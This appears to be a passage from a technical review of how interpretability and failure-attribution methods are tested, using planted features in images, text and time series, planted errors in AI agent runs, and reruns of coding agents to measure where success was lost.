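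Naagarajan and Streif ran a larger test of a similar kind, asking Mistral 24B to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each of 660 customer-service runs was to have failed. It rated 640 of them 100, including all 64 successes. These transcripts may not be enough to tell whether a run failed, because success depends on the final state of the database, and some successful runs end with the same polite handover to a human as the failures do.

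SOAP and OAT always score some step highest, so they would blame a step in every decoy. We could use successful runs to set a threshold below which they blame no step. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold for their failure detector this way. The detector combines the agent's activations with tool errors and the wording of the transcript. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failures. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, that means about 32 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

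Detecting a failed run is also easier than finding the step to blame. One part of their detector measures how far the activations at each step are from those in successful runs, and uses the largest distance as the run's score. For the Llama 70B airline agent, this score ranked a failed run above a successful one 83% of the time, though there were only 11 successes. The step with the largest distance matched the label in 31% of failures, while always naming the last step matched 67%. Most of those labels mark where the agent gave up, so the 31% doesn't measure how often the tool would find a real mistake.

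## What does planting a known answer in the data prove?

With natural data, nobody knows exactly which parts of an input a model relies on, so nobody can be sure an explanation of the model is right. To get around this, researchers can add something at a known place, such as a timestamp in the corner of an X-ray, make it predict the label, and train a model on the result. An attribution method should then point to the timestamp.

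This test works only if the model uses the timestamp. If the model can diagnose cancer from the tissue alone, a map that highlights the tissue may be correct, but the test would mark it wrong. Researchers therefore have to show that the model relies on the planted part, and their designs differ mainly in how they show it.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

For *BAM*, a collection described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), the researchers cut out 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random places onto 10 kinds of scene. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed parts of the images to see what each classifier relied on:

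| Test images | Accuracy of the object classifier | Accuracy of the scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object on its scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

A random guess among 10 classes scores 10%, so the dog matters to the object classifier and not to the scene classifier. An attribution method should therefore give the dog much more credit when explaining the object classifier than when explaining the scene classifier. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of any saliency map. Guided backpropagation showed very little difference, and it kept outlining the dog even when dogs appeared in every kind of scene and so gave no information about the scene.

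In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it left the classifier's output almost unchanged. Most methods still gave the patch much more credit than the scenery it covered, in over 80% of images. Plain gradients did well on this test but poorly at telling the two classifiers apart, so the ranking of methods depended on the test even within a single dataset.

The check on reliance has the same weakness as a deletion test, because it gives the scene classifier a kind of image that was not in its training data, a dog on plain grey.

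### Labels that only the planted part predicts

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this problem by making the rest of the image useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse.
2. Replace each label with the result of a coin toss, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts it.
3. Alter the photographs in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others alone.
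4. Train a classifier and test it on new photographs altered in the same way.

If the researchers instead keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, a classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With a coin toss (r = 0.5), that is 50%. Each pair of species has 200 test photographs, so the chance that such a classifier gets 95% of them right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. High accuracy therefore proves that the classifier uses the watermark.

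An earlier study had relied on correlation alone. The backgrounds of its pictures perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird, so the researchers expected explanations to highlight the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that data, it did well when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. Highlighting the background was therefore not the only right answer.

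A classifier can also rely on the absence of a feature, as several of Raff and Holt's networks did. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the classifier may use only the top, so Zhou and colleagues count credit at either place as correct.

They trained 100 classifiers using five kinds of image alteration, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, an attribution method should give nearly all the credit to the altered region, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its credit there, compared with 40% for a random map.

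Attention did worse on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in reviews labelled negative. The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

*Rationale models*, which select some of the words and classify the review from those alone, picked out the articles almost perfectly. To make the task harder, the researchers then changed the articles in one half of each review to match the label and those in the other half at random, so the text also contained useless articles that looked like the useful ones. The classifiers were just as accurate, but one of the two rationale models now often selected useless articles and missed useful ones.

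We could run the same test on a tool that explains a failure predictor. We would take successful agent runs, label them by coin toss, and insert a meaningless phrase at a random step of each run labelled "failure". If a predictor trained on these runs is accurate, a faithful explanation must point to the step with the phrase. This would only test faithfulness, because the phrase didn't make any run fail.

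### Grids in which the wrong cells can't matter

In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021), Böhle, Fritz and Schiele arranged nine ordinary photographs of different classes in a grid and used attribution methods to explain the classifier's score for one class. They measured the share of positive credit that fell on the photograph of that class. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one 1/9.

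The classifier still takes the whole grid as input, however. If two cells contain dogs of different breeds, features of one dog may raise the score for the other's breed, so a map that credits both dogs may be faithful. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this possibility with a version of the test called *DiFull*. It passes each photograph through the network separately and gives each its own final classifier, so nothing in one cell can affect the score for another, and any credit in a wrong cell must be an error.

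One test used grids of four images, with the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid but credited both copies in DiFull, where only one could have affected the score. It averages gradients over the whole grid before weighting the features, which discards the gradients' locations. Agents often repeat a tool call, so an interpretability tool with the same fault could blame a harmless copy of the call.

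Gradient-based methods applied to the input pixels did the reverse, scoring almost perfectly on DiFull but spreading their credit over the ordinary grid almost regardless of cell. Their DiFull score is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Rao and colleagues also note that DiFull can't show whether the credit inside the right cell is correct.

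### Time series with a marked block

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 artificial datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. In most of them, each example has 50 measurements at each of 50 time steps. They typically raised the values inside a marked block by 1 in one class and lowered them by 1 in the other. They report results for networks that classified more than 95% of examples correctly.

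The attribution methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right measurements. When one measurement at a time step got a high score, nearly all the others at that step did too. When Ismail and colleagues treated the same data as an image and used an image network, the maps highlighted the right measurements, so a method that works on images may not work on sequences. The methods whose top-ranked values caused the steepest fall in accuracy when masked usually had the lowest precision and recall, which is another reason to distrust deletion tests.

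Finding the right time is the half of the result that is useful for locating a faulty step. But raising the values in a block doesn't change any later values, whereas an agent's mistake changes what the agent does next. These datasets therefore don't test how well a method works when a mistake affects later steps.

Researchers still test attribution methods on time series with planted answers, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a software package for doing this. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025) describes its results on artificial data as "controlled validation" rather than a complete demonstration that the method generalizes to real time series.

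### Do the best methods on planted data stay the best?

One study allows a direct comparison. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, tested the same methods on three kinds of bag with labelled instances:

- *Digit bags* contain images of handwritten digits. The label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
- *Photographs* of objects in different surroundings, each cut into about 30 segments.
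- *Tissue images* from colon cancer, cut into an average of 264 patches. An image is positive if it contains at least one cell nucleus of a certain type.

The table gives the results for one of the four networks. The score is 1 when a method ranks all the instances that matter above the rest, and mistakes near the top of the ranking lower the score the most.

| Method | Digit bags | Photographs | Tissue |
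|---|---|---|---|
| MILLI | 0.947 | 0.823 | 0.753 |
| LIME, random subsets | 0.828 | 0.809 | 0.695 |
| SHAP, random subsets | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.695 |
| One Removed | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| Combined | 0.775 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| SHAP, guided subsets | 0.773 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| LIME, guided subsets | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.687 |
| Single | 0.722 | 0.825 | 0.815 |

Single runs the model on one instance at a time, One Removed leaves out one instance at a time, and Combined averages the two. The other methods run the model on many subsets of the bag and estimate each instance's effect from the results.

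Single ranks last on the digits but ties for first on the tissue. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between digits and tissue is −0.28, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few methods. The rank correlation between photographs and tissue is 0.82, although the top four methods on the photographs are too close together for their order to mean much.

This is probably because the digits interact, whereas each instance in the photographs and tissue images counts by itself. An 8 supports one label when it is alone and a different one when the bag also contains a 9, and Single can't detect this. The ranking therefore seems to carry over when the two problems have the same structure. The steps of an agent run interact, so a method's success on tissue images is weak evidence that it will work on transcripts.

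The network classified 97% of the digit bags correctly but only about 80% of the tissue images, so on the tissue images it may sometimes have relied on something other than the labelled nuclei. A faithful explanation would then lose points. Any test of transfer has this problem, since it requires knowing what the model uses in natural data, and researchers plant answers because they don't know this.

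In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the classifiers reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers used ten attribution methods to test which label-free measures best agreed with the known answer, then repeated the test on FunnyBirds, an earlier artificial dataset, for comparison.

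Average Drop, which keeps only the highlighted pixels and measures how much confidence the classifier loses, agreed least with the known answer on both datasets. ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues designed by combining ROAD with two other measures, agreed most on the shapes but was about level with ROAD alone on FunnyBirds. A measure that does badly on two datasets with planted answers is probably a bad one, but neither dataset shows which measure is best for natural photographs.

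Their known answer may also be wrong, because a classifier might recognize a triangle by one corner. A map that marked only that corner would be faithful to the classifier but would score badly against the full triangle.

### A signal the user does not suspect

In all these tests, the researcher knows what to look for, but someone checking a real model usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines how much this matters for detecting *spurious signals*, which predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to it.

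In one experiment, researchers trained a model to judge age from X-rays of hands and put a hospital tag on every image from the youngest group. To confirm that the model relied on the tag, they added it to untagged images that the model had assigned to older groups and counted how many moved to the youngest group. They classed a model as relying on the tag if more than 85% moved. They also trained normal models, in which fewer than 10% moved.

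The table shows how closely each method's maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | X-rays, model relies on tag | X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
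| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but also in normal models that ignored it. On the dog photographs the difference was small, and plain gradients highlighted the tag more in the models that ignored it. If only the models that relied on the tag had been tested, the results would have looked like successes and these false alarms would have gone unnoticed. A planted test therefore needs both a model that uses the planted part and one that doesn't.

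Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only images without one, and no map of such an image can highlight the tag. For three of the four methods, the maps of untagged X-rays differed considerably between the two models, but a user normally has no clean model to compare with. A blurred background was harder to detect with these methods than a tag, even when the researchers knew it was there.

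Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a planted signal and nobody had warned the participants, the median answer was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants warned about possible spurious signals, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which tests a concept the user must name in advance.

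*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. Even if an explanation contains a usable trace of the signal, a person still has to recognize it. A developer reading a failed agent run has the same problem, because they rarely know beforehand what kind of mistake to expect.

### Why a miss counts for more than a hit

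Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct attributions on real images. They argue that failure is more informative, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 tools can find natural mistakes, and an easy planted test passes 95% of those 300 and 70% of the other 700.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that find natural mistakes | 285 | 15 |
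| Tools that don't | 490 | 210 |

Passing the test raises the chance that a tool works on natural mistakes from 30% to 37% (285/775), and failing lowers it to 7% (15/225).

Passing a harder test is stronger evidence that a tool works. If 80% of the tools that work passed and only 20% of those that don't, a pass would raise the chance that a tool works from 30% to 63%. A test can be made harder by adding lookalikes, such as the articles in the beer reviews, or by spreading the signal over several places. It also helps if whoever plants the signal didn't choose or tune the tool.

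A miss should count this heavily only if the planted problem is an easier version of the natural one. Single's low score on the digit bags would not have justified rejecting it for tissue images, because the digits were a different problem. A problem that looks easy to a person may also be hard for an attribution method. When Zhou and colleagues made their alterations more visible, SHAP gave more credit to watermarks, but they found no consistent improvement for other methods or alterations.

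Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model: training models that are certain to use known features and checking that the planned method finds them. For a tool that explains a failure predictor, the dry run should use data that resembles the transcripts the tool will analyse, including their length, repeated tool calls and the way later steps depend on earlier ones. Testing whether a tool can find the step that made the agent fail is different, and requires planting mistakes in the agent's own runs.

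## Can errors planted in agent runs stand in for natural failures?

Planting a mistake in an agent's run produces a step label without anyone having to read the transcript. A successful run by the airline agent shows how:

1. Take a run that succeeded. Here the agent entered the right booking number and moved the passenger to a new flight.
2. Alter one step. At step 3, swap two digits of the booking number.
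3. Let the agent continue, so that the later steps respond to the wrong number.
4. Check the outcome. If the run now fails, keep it and label step 3. If the agent notices the mistake and recovers, discard the run.

A wrong number planted in an agent run changes what happens next, unlike a watermark planted in a photograph. The label therefore identifies the cause of the failure, not just what a predictor relies on.

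### How the builders differ

*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a large collection of 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, with step labels. Each failed run begins as an exact replay of a successful run, up to a chosen step. Xu and Gao (2026) explain in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the method then adds an instruction to the agent's prompt, for that step only, to make a particular kind of error, and lets the agent continue. The 17 kinds of error include repeating an action, claiming a false memory and skipping a check. According to Jin and colleagues, only runs that turn from success to failure are included.

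In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write the alterations. They prompted it to find the most critical step and propose a specific change, such as making a function return nothing. If the run still succeeded, they tried another step. They also labelled natural failures by having the same model correct one step at a time until the run succeeded. The two methods together produced 2,476 labelled runs, but the published totals don't show how many came from each.

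Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the 9,533 failed runs in *Aegis* using 14 kinds of error that earlier researchers had identified in more than 150 natural failures. A language model plants each error by changing what an agent reads before it acts or by replacing what the agent wrote. One run can contain errors by several agents. The labels name the agents and the kinds of error, but not the steps.

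*Who&When Pro* objects that AgenTracer and Aegis regenerate the whole run, so the steps before the planted error can differ from the original. If the error was planted at step 3 but the agent makes a new mistake at step 2 of the regenerated run, the label will still mark step 3 as the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) relays this objection and notes that it comes with no figure for how often this happens. AgenTracer's published formula replaces one action and re-simulates only what follows, so the objection to AgenTracer would have to be about its implementation.

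Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a fourth tool, *StepFinder*, on runs written by a language model. They gave the model a failed run and asked it to write another with the same question and team of agents but a different mistake. The model also supplied the label. The paper doesn't describe executing the new runs or checking their outcomes. The training data are therefore further from real runs than Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues suggest when they describe StepFinder as trained on corrupted runs.

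| Collection | Failed runs | Source of the mistake | Outcome check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | the agent, following an added instruction | yes | step |
| AgenTracer | 2,476, some natural | a second model, which rewrites an action | yes | step and agent |
| Aegis | 9,533 | a second model, which changes an agent's input or output | yes | agents and kinds of error |
| StepFinder | 4,168 | a model that writes the whole run | none described | step and agent |

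### What a changed outcome proves

An agent that succeeds once may fail on a rerun even if nothing is changed, so a failure after a step is altered may be due to chance. Suppose we alter one step in each of 1,000 successful runs. In 400 of them the alteration guarantees failure. In the other 600 it is harmless, but the agent still fails 20% of the time when it continues from that step. The outcome check keeps the 400 + 120 = 520 runs that fail, and in 120 of these (23%) the altered step is wrongly labelled as the cause.

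Retrying makes this worse, because AgenTracer's procedure stops at the first alteration that coincides with a failure. If each harmless alteration has a 20% chance of coinciding with one, five attempts will produce a false label 67% of the time.

The remedy is to also continue the same run *unaltered* from the same step and compare the outcomes. Five continuations of each kind can be enough. If all five altered ones fail and all five unaltered ones succeed, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 252, given that five of the ten fail. AgenTracer's published algorithm includes no such control. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes one method that does, ReplayRCA, which compares each changed action with a placebo that repeats the original action. *VERSE* (2026) takes a smaller precaution, replaying a successful coding run once without modification and requiring it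 to succeed again before planting a fault. This catches changes in the environment's behaviour, but one replay gives little information about how often the agent would fail by chance.

Kong and colleagues try to remove chance by setting the agents' temperature to 0 and fixing the random seed. They argue that any failure must then result from the planted error. These settings remove the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that it may still be impossible to replay a run exactly when a company hosts the model.

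Even with a good control, a changed outcome shows only that the planted error was enough to make this run fail, not that the agent would make that error by itself. An agent that really misreads Saturday as Friday may keep misreading it, whereas an agent instructed to make the mistake for one step returns to its usual competence straight afterwards. Agents may therefore repair planted errors more often than natural ones.

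The outcome check also discards every run in which the agent repairs the planted mistake. That is right for a collection of failures, but a tool used on real transcripts has to distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones. Builders could keep the discarded runs to test for this. Each run succeeds despite a mistake at a known step, so a tool that looks for the decisive step should blame nothing in it.

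Planted failures also come from different tasks than natural ones. Shen and colleagues' coding agent ran eight times on each of 150 tasks and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 tasks never. Errors are planted in successful runs, and about 75% of those came from the 77 tasks it always solved. About 58% of its failures came from the 28 tasks it never solved, which offer no successful run to alter. Planting errors in every successful run would therefore produce failures mostly on tasks the agent handles reliably, and none on the tasks behind most of its real failures. Using only the 77 reliable tasks would reduce chance failures, but then no planted failure would come from a task the agent had failed naturally.

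### Where planted mistakes fall

Planted errors can occur at very different steps from natural ones. Xu and Gao tested a rule that always names the last or the second-last step, whichever works better for each agent system. It was right on 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs in Who&When Pro. For Magentic-One, always naming the last step was right in 56.0% of 811 planted failures, compared with 12.1% of the natural failures in Who&When.

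The video runs have the same weakness. Always naming the last step scored 63.3% on average across two video agents, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. For one agent, GPT-4.1 itself named the last step in 744 of 748 runs.

The outcome check may be part of the reason. If an agent has a 10% chance of repairing a mistake at each later step, a mistake at step 1 of 20 remains unrepaired at the end 14% of the time, compared with 90% for one at step 19. Natural failures are selected the same way, but many come from harder tasks, where the agent is probably less able to recover.

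A late mistake is also an easier test in one respect, because it can affect only the few steps that follow. In real debugging, the error can be much further from the end of the run. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of long runs, the median distance from the original error to the end ranges from 24 to 186 steps, depending on the source.

Planted errors don't have to come late in a run. The AFTraj collection contains both planted and natural errors. On 468 of its failures, always blaming one fixed step was right for 40.5% of the planted errors and 34.4% of the natural ones. A builder could choose which steps to alter so that the planted errors end up in similar positions to the errors in a hand-labelled sample.

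### How planted mistakes read

The wording can also reveal which mistake was planted. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word counts from Who&When Pro. It scores each step separately and picks the highest-scoring one, so it can't check a step against earlier ones. Using only the agent's written reasoning, the classifier found the planted step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a system that does household tasks in a text game. GPT-4.1 read the whole transcript of each run and found the step in 58.8% of them. For smolagents, the only other system in the collection that records its reasoning, the classifier found the planted step in 95.2% of 3,276 runs.

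Some of the planted text is plainly artificial. In 53 ALFAgent runs, the instruction was to repeat an action. In 46 of them, the reasoning at the planted step begins with "Repetitive loop". In the other seven, the planted step is the first one, and its reasoning begins with a statement that there are no prior actions to repeat. Deleting such phrases and retraining the classifier only lowered its accuracy to 98.4%, so the signal is spread over ordinary words such as "already" and "now".

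Xu and Gao acknowledge another explanation: a planted step may state its mistake so plainly that nobody needs the context to spot it. In one run, for example, an agent that must find a cellphone decides that a CD is close enough. Natural mistakes might be just as plain, so they also compared planted and natural errors within AFTraj. They tested one classifier that uses a step's words and another that uses only features such as its length, position and speaker. The word-based classifier did better on planted errors, scoring 64.2% against 44.6%, but worse on natural errors, scoring 58.1% against 63.1%.

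A tool trained on planted errors can score well by learning something unrelated to mistakes. In ALFAgent's runs, the steps after the planted error contain no recorded reasoning because of how the builders resumed the agent. Xu and Gao trained two small Qwen models on the step labels, and both scored at least 99.7% on new runs. When they filled the blank fields with plausible reasoning and left the error unchanged, the smaller model fell to about 1% and the larger one to between 64% and 69%. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these labels, lost 4 points.

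People may also locate planted errors more easily than natural ones. *AgentDrift* (2026) reports 94.5% human agreement on the error step in TrajBench, a set of 63,484 altered runs. Annotators of natural failures agreed much less often, though the studies don't all measure agreement in the same way.

A run with one planted error is good apart from that error and its consequences, so the step that looks out of place is probably the one to blame. A natural failure may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless, so planting a harmless mistake beside the harmful one would make the test more realistic.

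Aegis allows several errors per run, but this creates a scoring problem. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, and blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2%. The gap was clear only when scoring required exactly the right set of agents, where GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

### Scores on planted and natural failures

AFTraj allows the most direct comparison. Xu and Gao tested six methods on 163 of its failures, 108 planted and 55 natural. Each method processes the run as it unfolds and must identify the faulty step when it first raises an alarm.

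| Method | Planted | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a model's activations, trained | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Word classifier, trained | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 26.9% | 50.9% | 35.0% |

Planted errors were much easier than natural ones for the two trained methods, but harder for three of the four prompted models. The probe ranks fifth on natural failures alone, but first overall because two-thirds of the failures are planted. DeepSeek would overtake it if fewer than 63% were planted.

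Some of this gap has other causes. The training data contained 421 planted failures and 217 natural ones. All the coding failures were planted, while most failures on agentic tasks (as opposed to coding and mathematics) were natural. Among the 68 agentic failures, the probe's advantage on planted errors shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, and an advantage of 8.5 points could be chance in so small a sample. The table is therefore good evidence that the mix of failures can determine how methods rank, but weaker evidence that planting by itself causes the difference.

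AgenTracer offers the best sign that a tool can learn something useful from planted errors. On the natural failures in Who&When, its starting model, Qwen3-8B, found the labelled step in 7 of the 126 CaptainAgent runs and 2 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. After training, it found the step in 47 and 12. But the training data also included natural failures, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues report no version trained on planted errors alone. Their own test set mixes the two kinds too. On that set, the trained model scored 57.6% on mathematics runs and 18.9% on coding runs, so the subject may matter as much as where the errors came from.

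StepFinder was trained only on invented failures, and its results on natural ones are mixed. Zhu and colleagues report scores of 29.63% on the CaptainAgent runs and 22.99% on the Magentic-One runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, who combined it with Qwen3.5-9B, measured 15.87% and 13.33% on test portions of the same runs. These lower scores still beat random guessing, but always naming the same step number does better on the CaptainAgent portion (26.0%) and about as well on the Magentic-One portion (13.4%).

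The two teams used different language models to represent the steps, which may explain part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also chose separate settings for each part of Who&When and report versions of StepFinder optimized for different measures on that benchmark, which suggests that the test runs influenced the choice. One of those settings controls how strongly StepFinder favours early steps. Favouring them helps on Who&When, where natural mistakes tend to come early, but would make StepFinder less accurate on the late errors in much of Who&When Pro.

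## Can re-running the agent show where a run was lost?

We can only plant errors in runs that would otherwise have succeeded. To examine a natural failure, we can restore the agent to its state after a given step, let it continue many times, and count how often it succeeds. This isn't possible with photographs, because their parts don't happen one after another. The check needs no step labels, since the automatic test that marked the original run as a failure can also mark every continuation.

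### The chance of success after each step

The *prefix value* is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given step of the run. Let hₜ be the history up to and including step t, and let B be the largest number of steps the agent may take. Shen and colleagues define

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, with B − t steps left)

V(hₜ) is the chance of success after step t. It starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and is 0 at the end of a failed run. The *drop* at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), or how much the chance of success fell during that step.

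Suppose an agent starts with a 0.75 chance of success and fails after four steps:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 27% |

The drops add up to 0.75, so dividing a step's drop by 0.75 gives its share of the loss. A negative share would mean the agent partly recovered at that step.

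Shen and colleagues define the *point of no return* as the first step after which the value stays below 0.15. They use a threshold above zero because no number of reruns could prove that every possible continuation fails. Here the point of no return is step 4.

The step with the largest drop may differ from the decisive step, because a drop compares what the agent did with what it usually does. Suppose an agent always fails if it misreads a date and succeeds 80% of the time if it reads the date correctly. If it misreads the date in 10% of attempts, its chance of success before reading the date is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and misreading it lowers that chance from 0.72 to 0. If it misreads the date in 90% of attempts, the same mistake lowers the chance only from 0.08 to 0. Correcting the date would raise the chance from 0 to 0.8 in both cases.

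The agent's chance of success can also drop without a mistake, for example if the last seat on a flight sells while the agent is searching.

### Measuring 107 failures

Shen and colleagues measured these values for two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps. The main agent uses Qwen3.6-27B. The weaker agent uses Qwen3.5-9B and solved 34% of its runs. The researchers chose failures from tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, and obtained curves for 47 failures by the main agent and 60 by the weaker one.

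To restore a run, they repeat its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computer environment and check that each result matches the record. The agent then receives the recorded messages, with nothing added, and continues with a new random seed and the steps it has left. Running this at every step would be wasteful, so they search for the drop:

1. Run 8 continuations at every fifth step up to step 50, and at every tenth step after that.
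2. Where two neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, test the midpoint and keep halving the interval until the drop lies between two consecutive steps. Do this for up to three intervals.
3. Raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. Look for the point of no return using 24 continuations per step. If none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the value is 0.10, which is low enough. If one succeeds, the limit is 0.19, which isn't.
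5. Run 16 continuations before and after each step that a judge blamed.

One curve took 331 continuations on average, including 55 for the last stage.

Chance can create apparent drops. If the true value is 0.5 throughout, eight continuations per step might give five successes at one step and three at the next. Shen and colleagues therefore fit a curve that can never rise and measure the drops on that curve. The fit hides real recoveries, but they found only two clear ones in the main agent's 47 curves.

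The method was tested on 2,000 artificial curves with known answers before it was used on real runs. When the value fell suddenly by at least 0.4, the method placed the drop within one step of its true position 94% of the time. It found a point of no return in every curve that fell to zero and in none that stayed flat.

### What happened at the steps judges blamed

The usual alternative to human annotation is to give a language model the transcript and ask it to find the first mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a mistake as a thought or action that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led the task away from success. Two annotators using this definition agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73, but the best of six frontier models found the annotated step in only 26.8% of coding runs.

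Shen and colleagues gave the same instructions to four OpenAI models and measured whether the agent had lost anything at the steps they blamed. For the main agent's 47 failures, the judges named a step 162 times:

| Position of the named step | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

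Seven out of 162 is low, but the position of the largest drop is itself uncertain, so some judges may have named the right step and been marked wrong. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their measurement by drawing new outcomes from each fitted curve, the full search found the same step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each came within three steps of the measured drop in 32% of failures.

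The continuations around the blamed steps are better evidence, because they don't depend on where the largest drop was. The judges' answers covered 95 different steps. The measured success rate didn't fall at 64 of these, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. With 16 continuations on each side, a true fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would go unnoticed about a third of the time, so the true success rate probably fell slightly at some of the 64 steps. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 would go unnoticed only about 5% of the time. The judges therefore seldom blamed a step where the agent's chance of success fell sharply. Results were similar for the weaker agent's failures, where the success rate fell by at least 0.2 at 12 of 217 answers.

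In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. It read the relevant code at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided the fault was elsewhere and searched for another part of the code. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded, although the search itself changed nothing. Three judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and OpenAI o3 blamed step 49, a test run that passed.

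In another failed run, the agent was working on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and its chance of success fell from 0.65 to 0 at step 19. All four judges missed this loss and answered that the run contained no mistake. When Shen and colleagues later restarted the task from the beginning eight times, the agent succeeded seven times.

A label can be correct under Rahman and colleagues' definition even when the success rate of the re-runs doesn't drop. This would happen with an agent that nearly always misreads the date. Such a label may help a developer improve the agent, but it doesn't show when this run became worse than the agent's usual attempt.

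### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues call a failure sudden if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, as step 2 does in the four-step example. By this measure, the main agent had 17 sudden failures and 30 gradual ones, and the weaker agent had 20 and 40.

The method can mislabel a sudden loss as gradual. In the artificial tests, it recognized 79% of one kind of sudden loss and 97% of another, and it mislabelled 1% of gradual losses as sudden. Even if it caught only 79% of sudden losses here, the 17 it detected would suggest a true total of about 21, so most losses would still be gradual.

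*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports almost the opposite, that 97% of 1,329 failures by SWE-agent were sudden. But it looks for abrupt changes in the pattern of recorded steps and doesn't rerun the agent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent's chance of success can fall gradually over many steps before anything in the log looks unusual.

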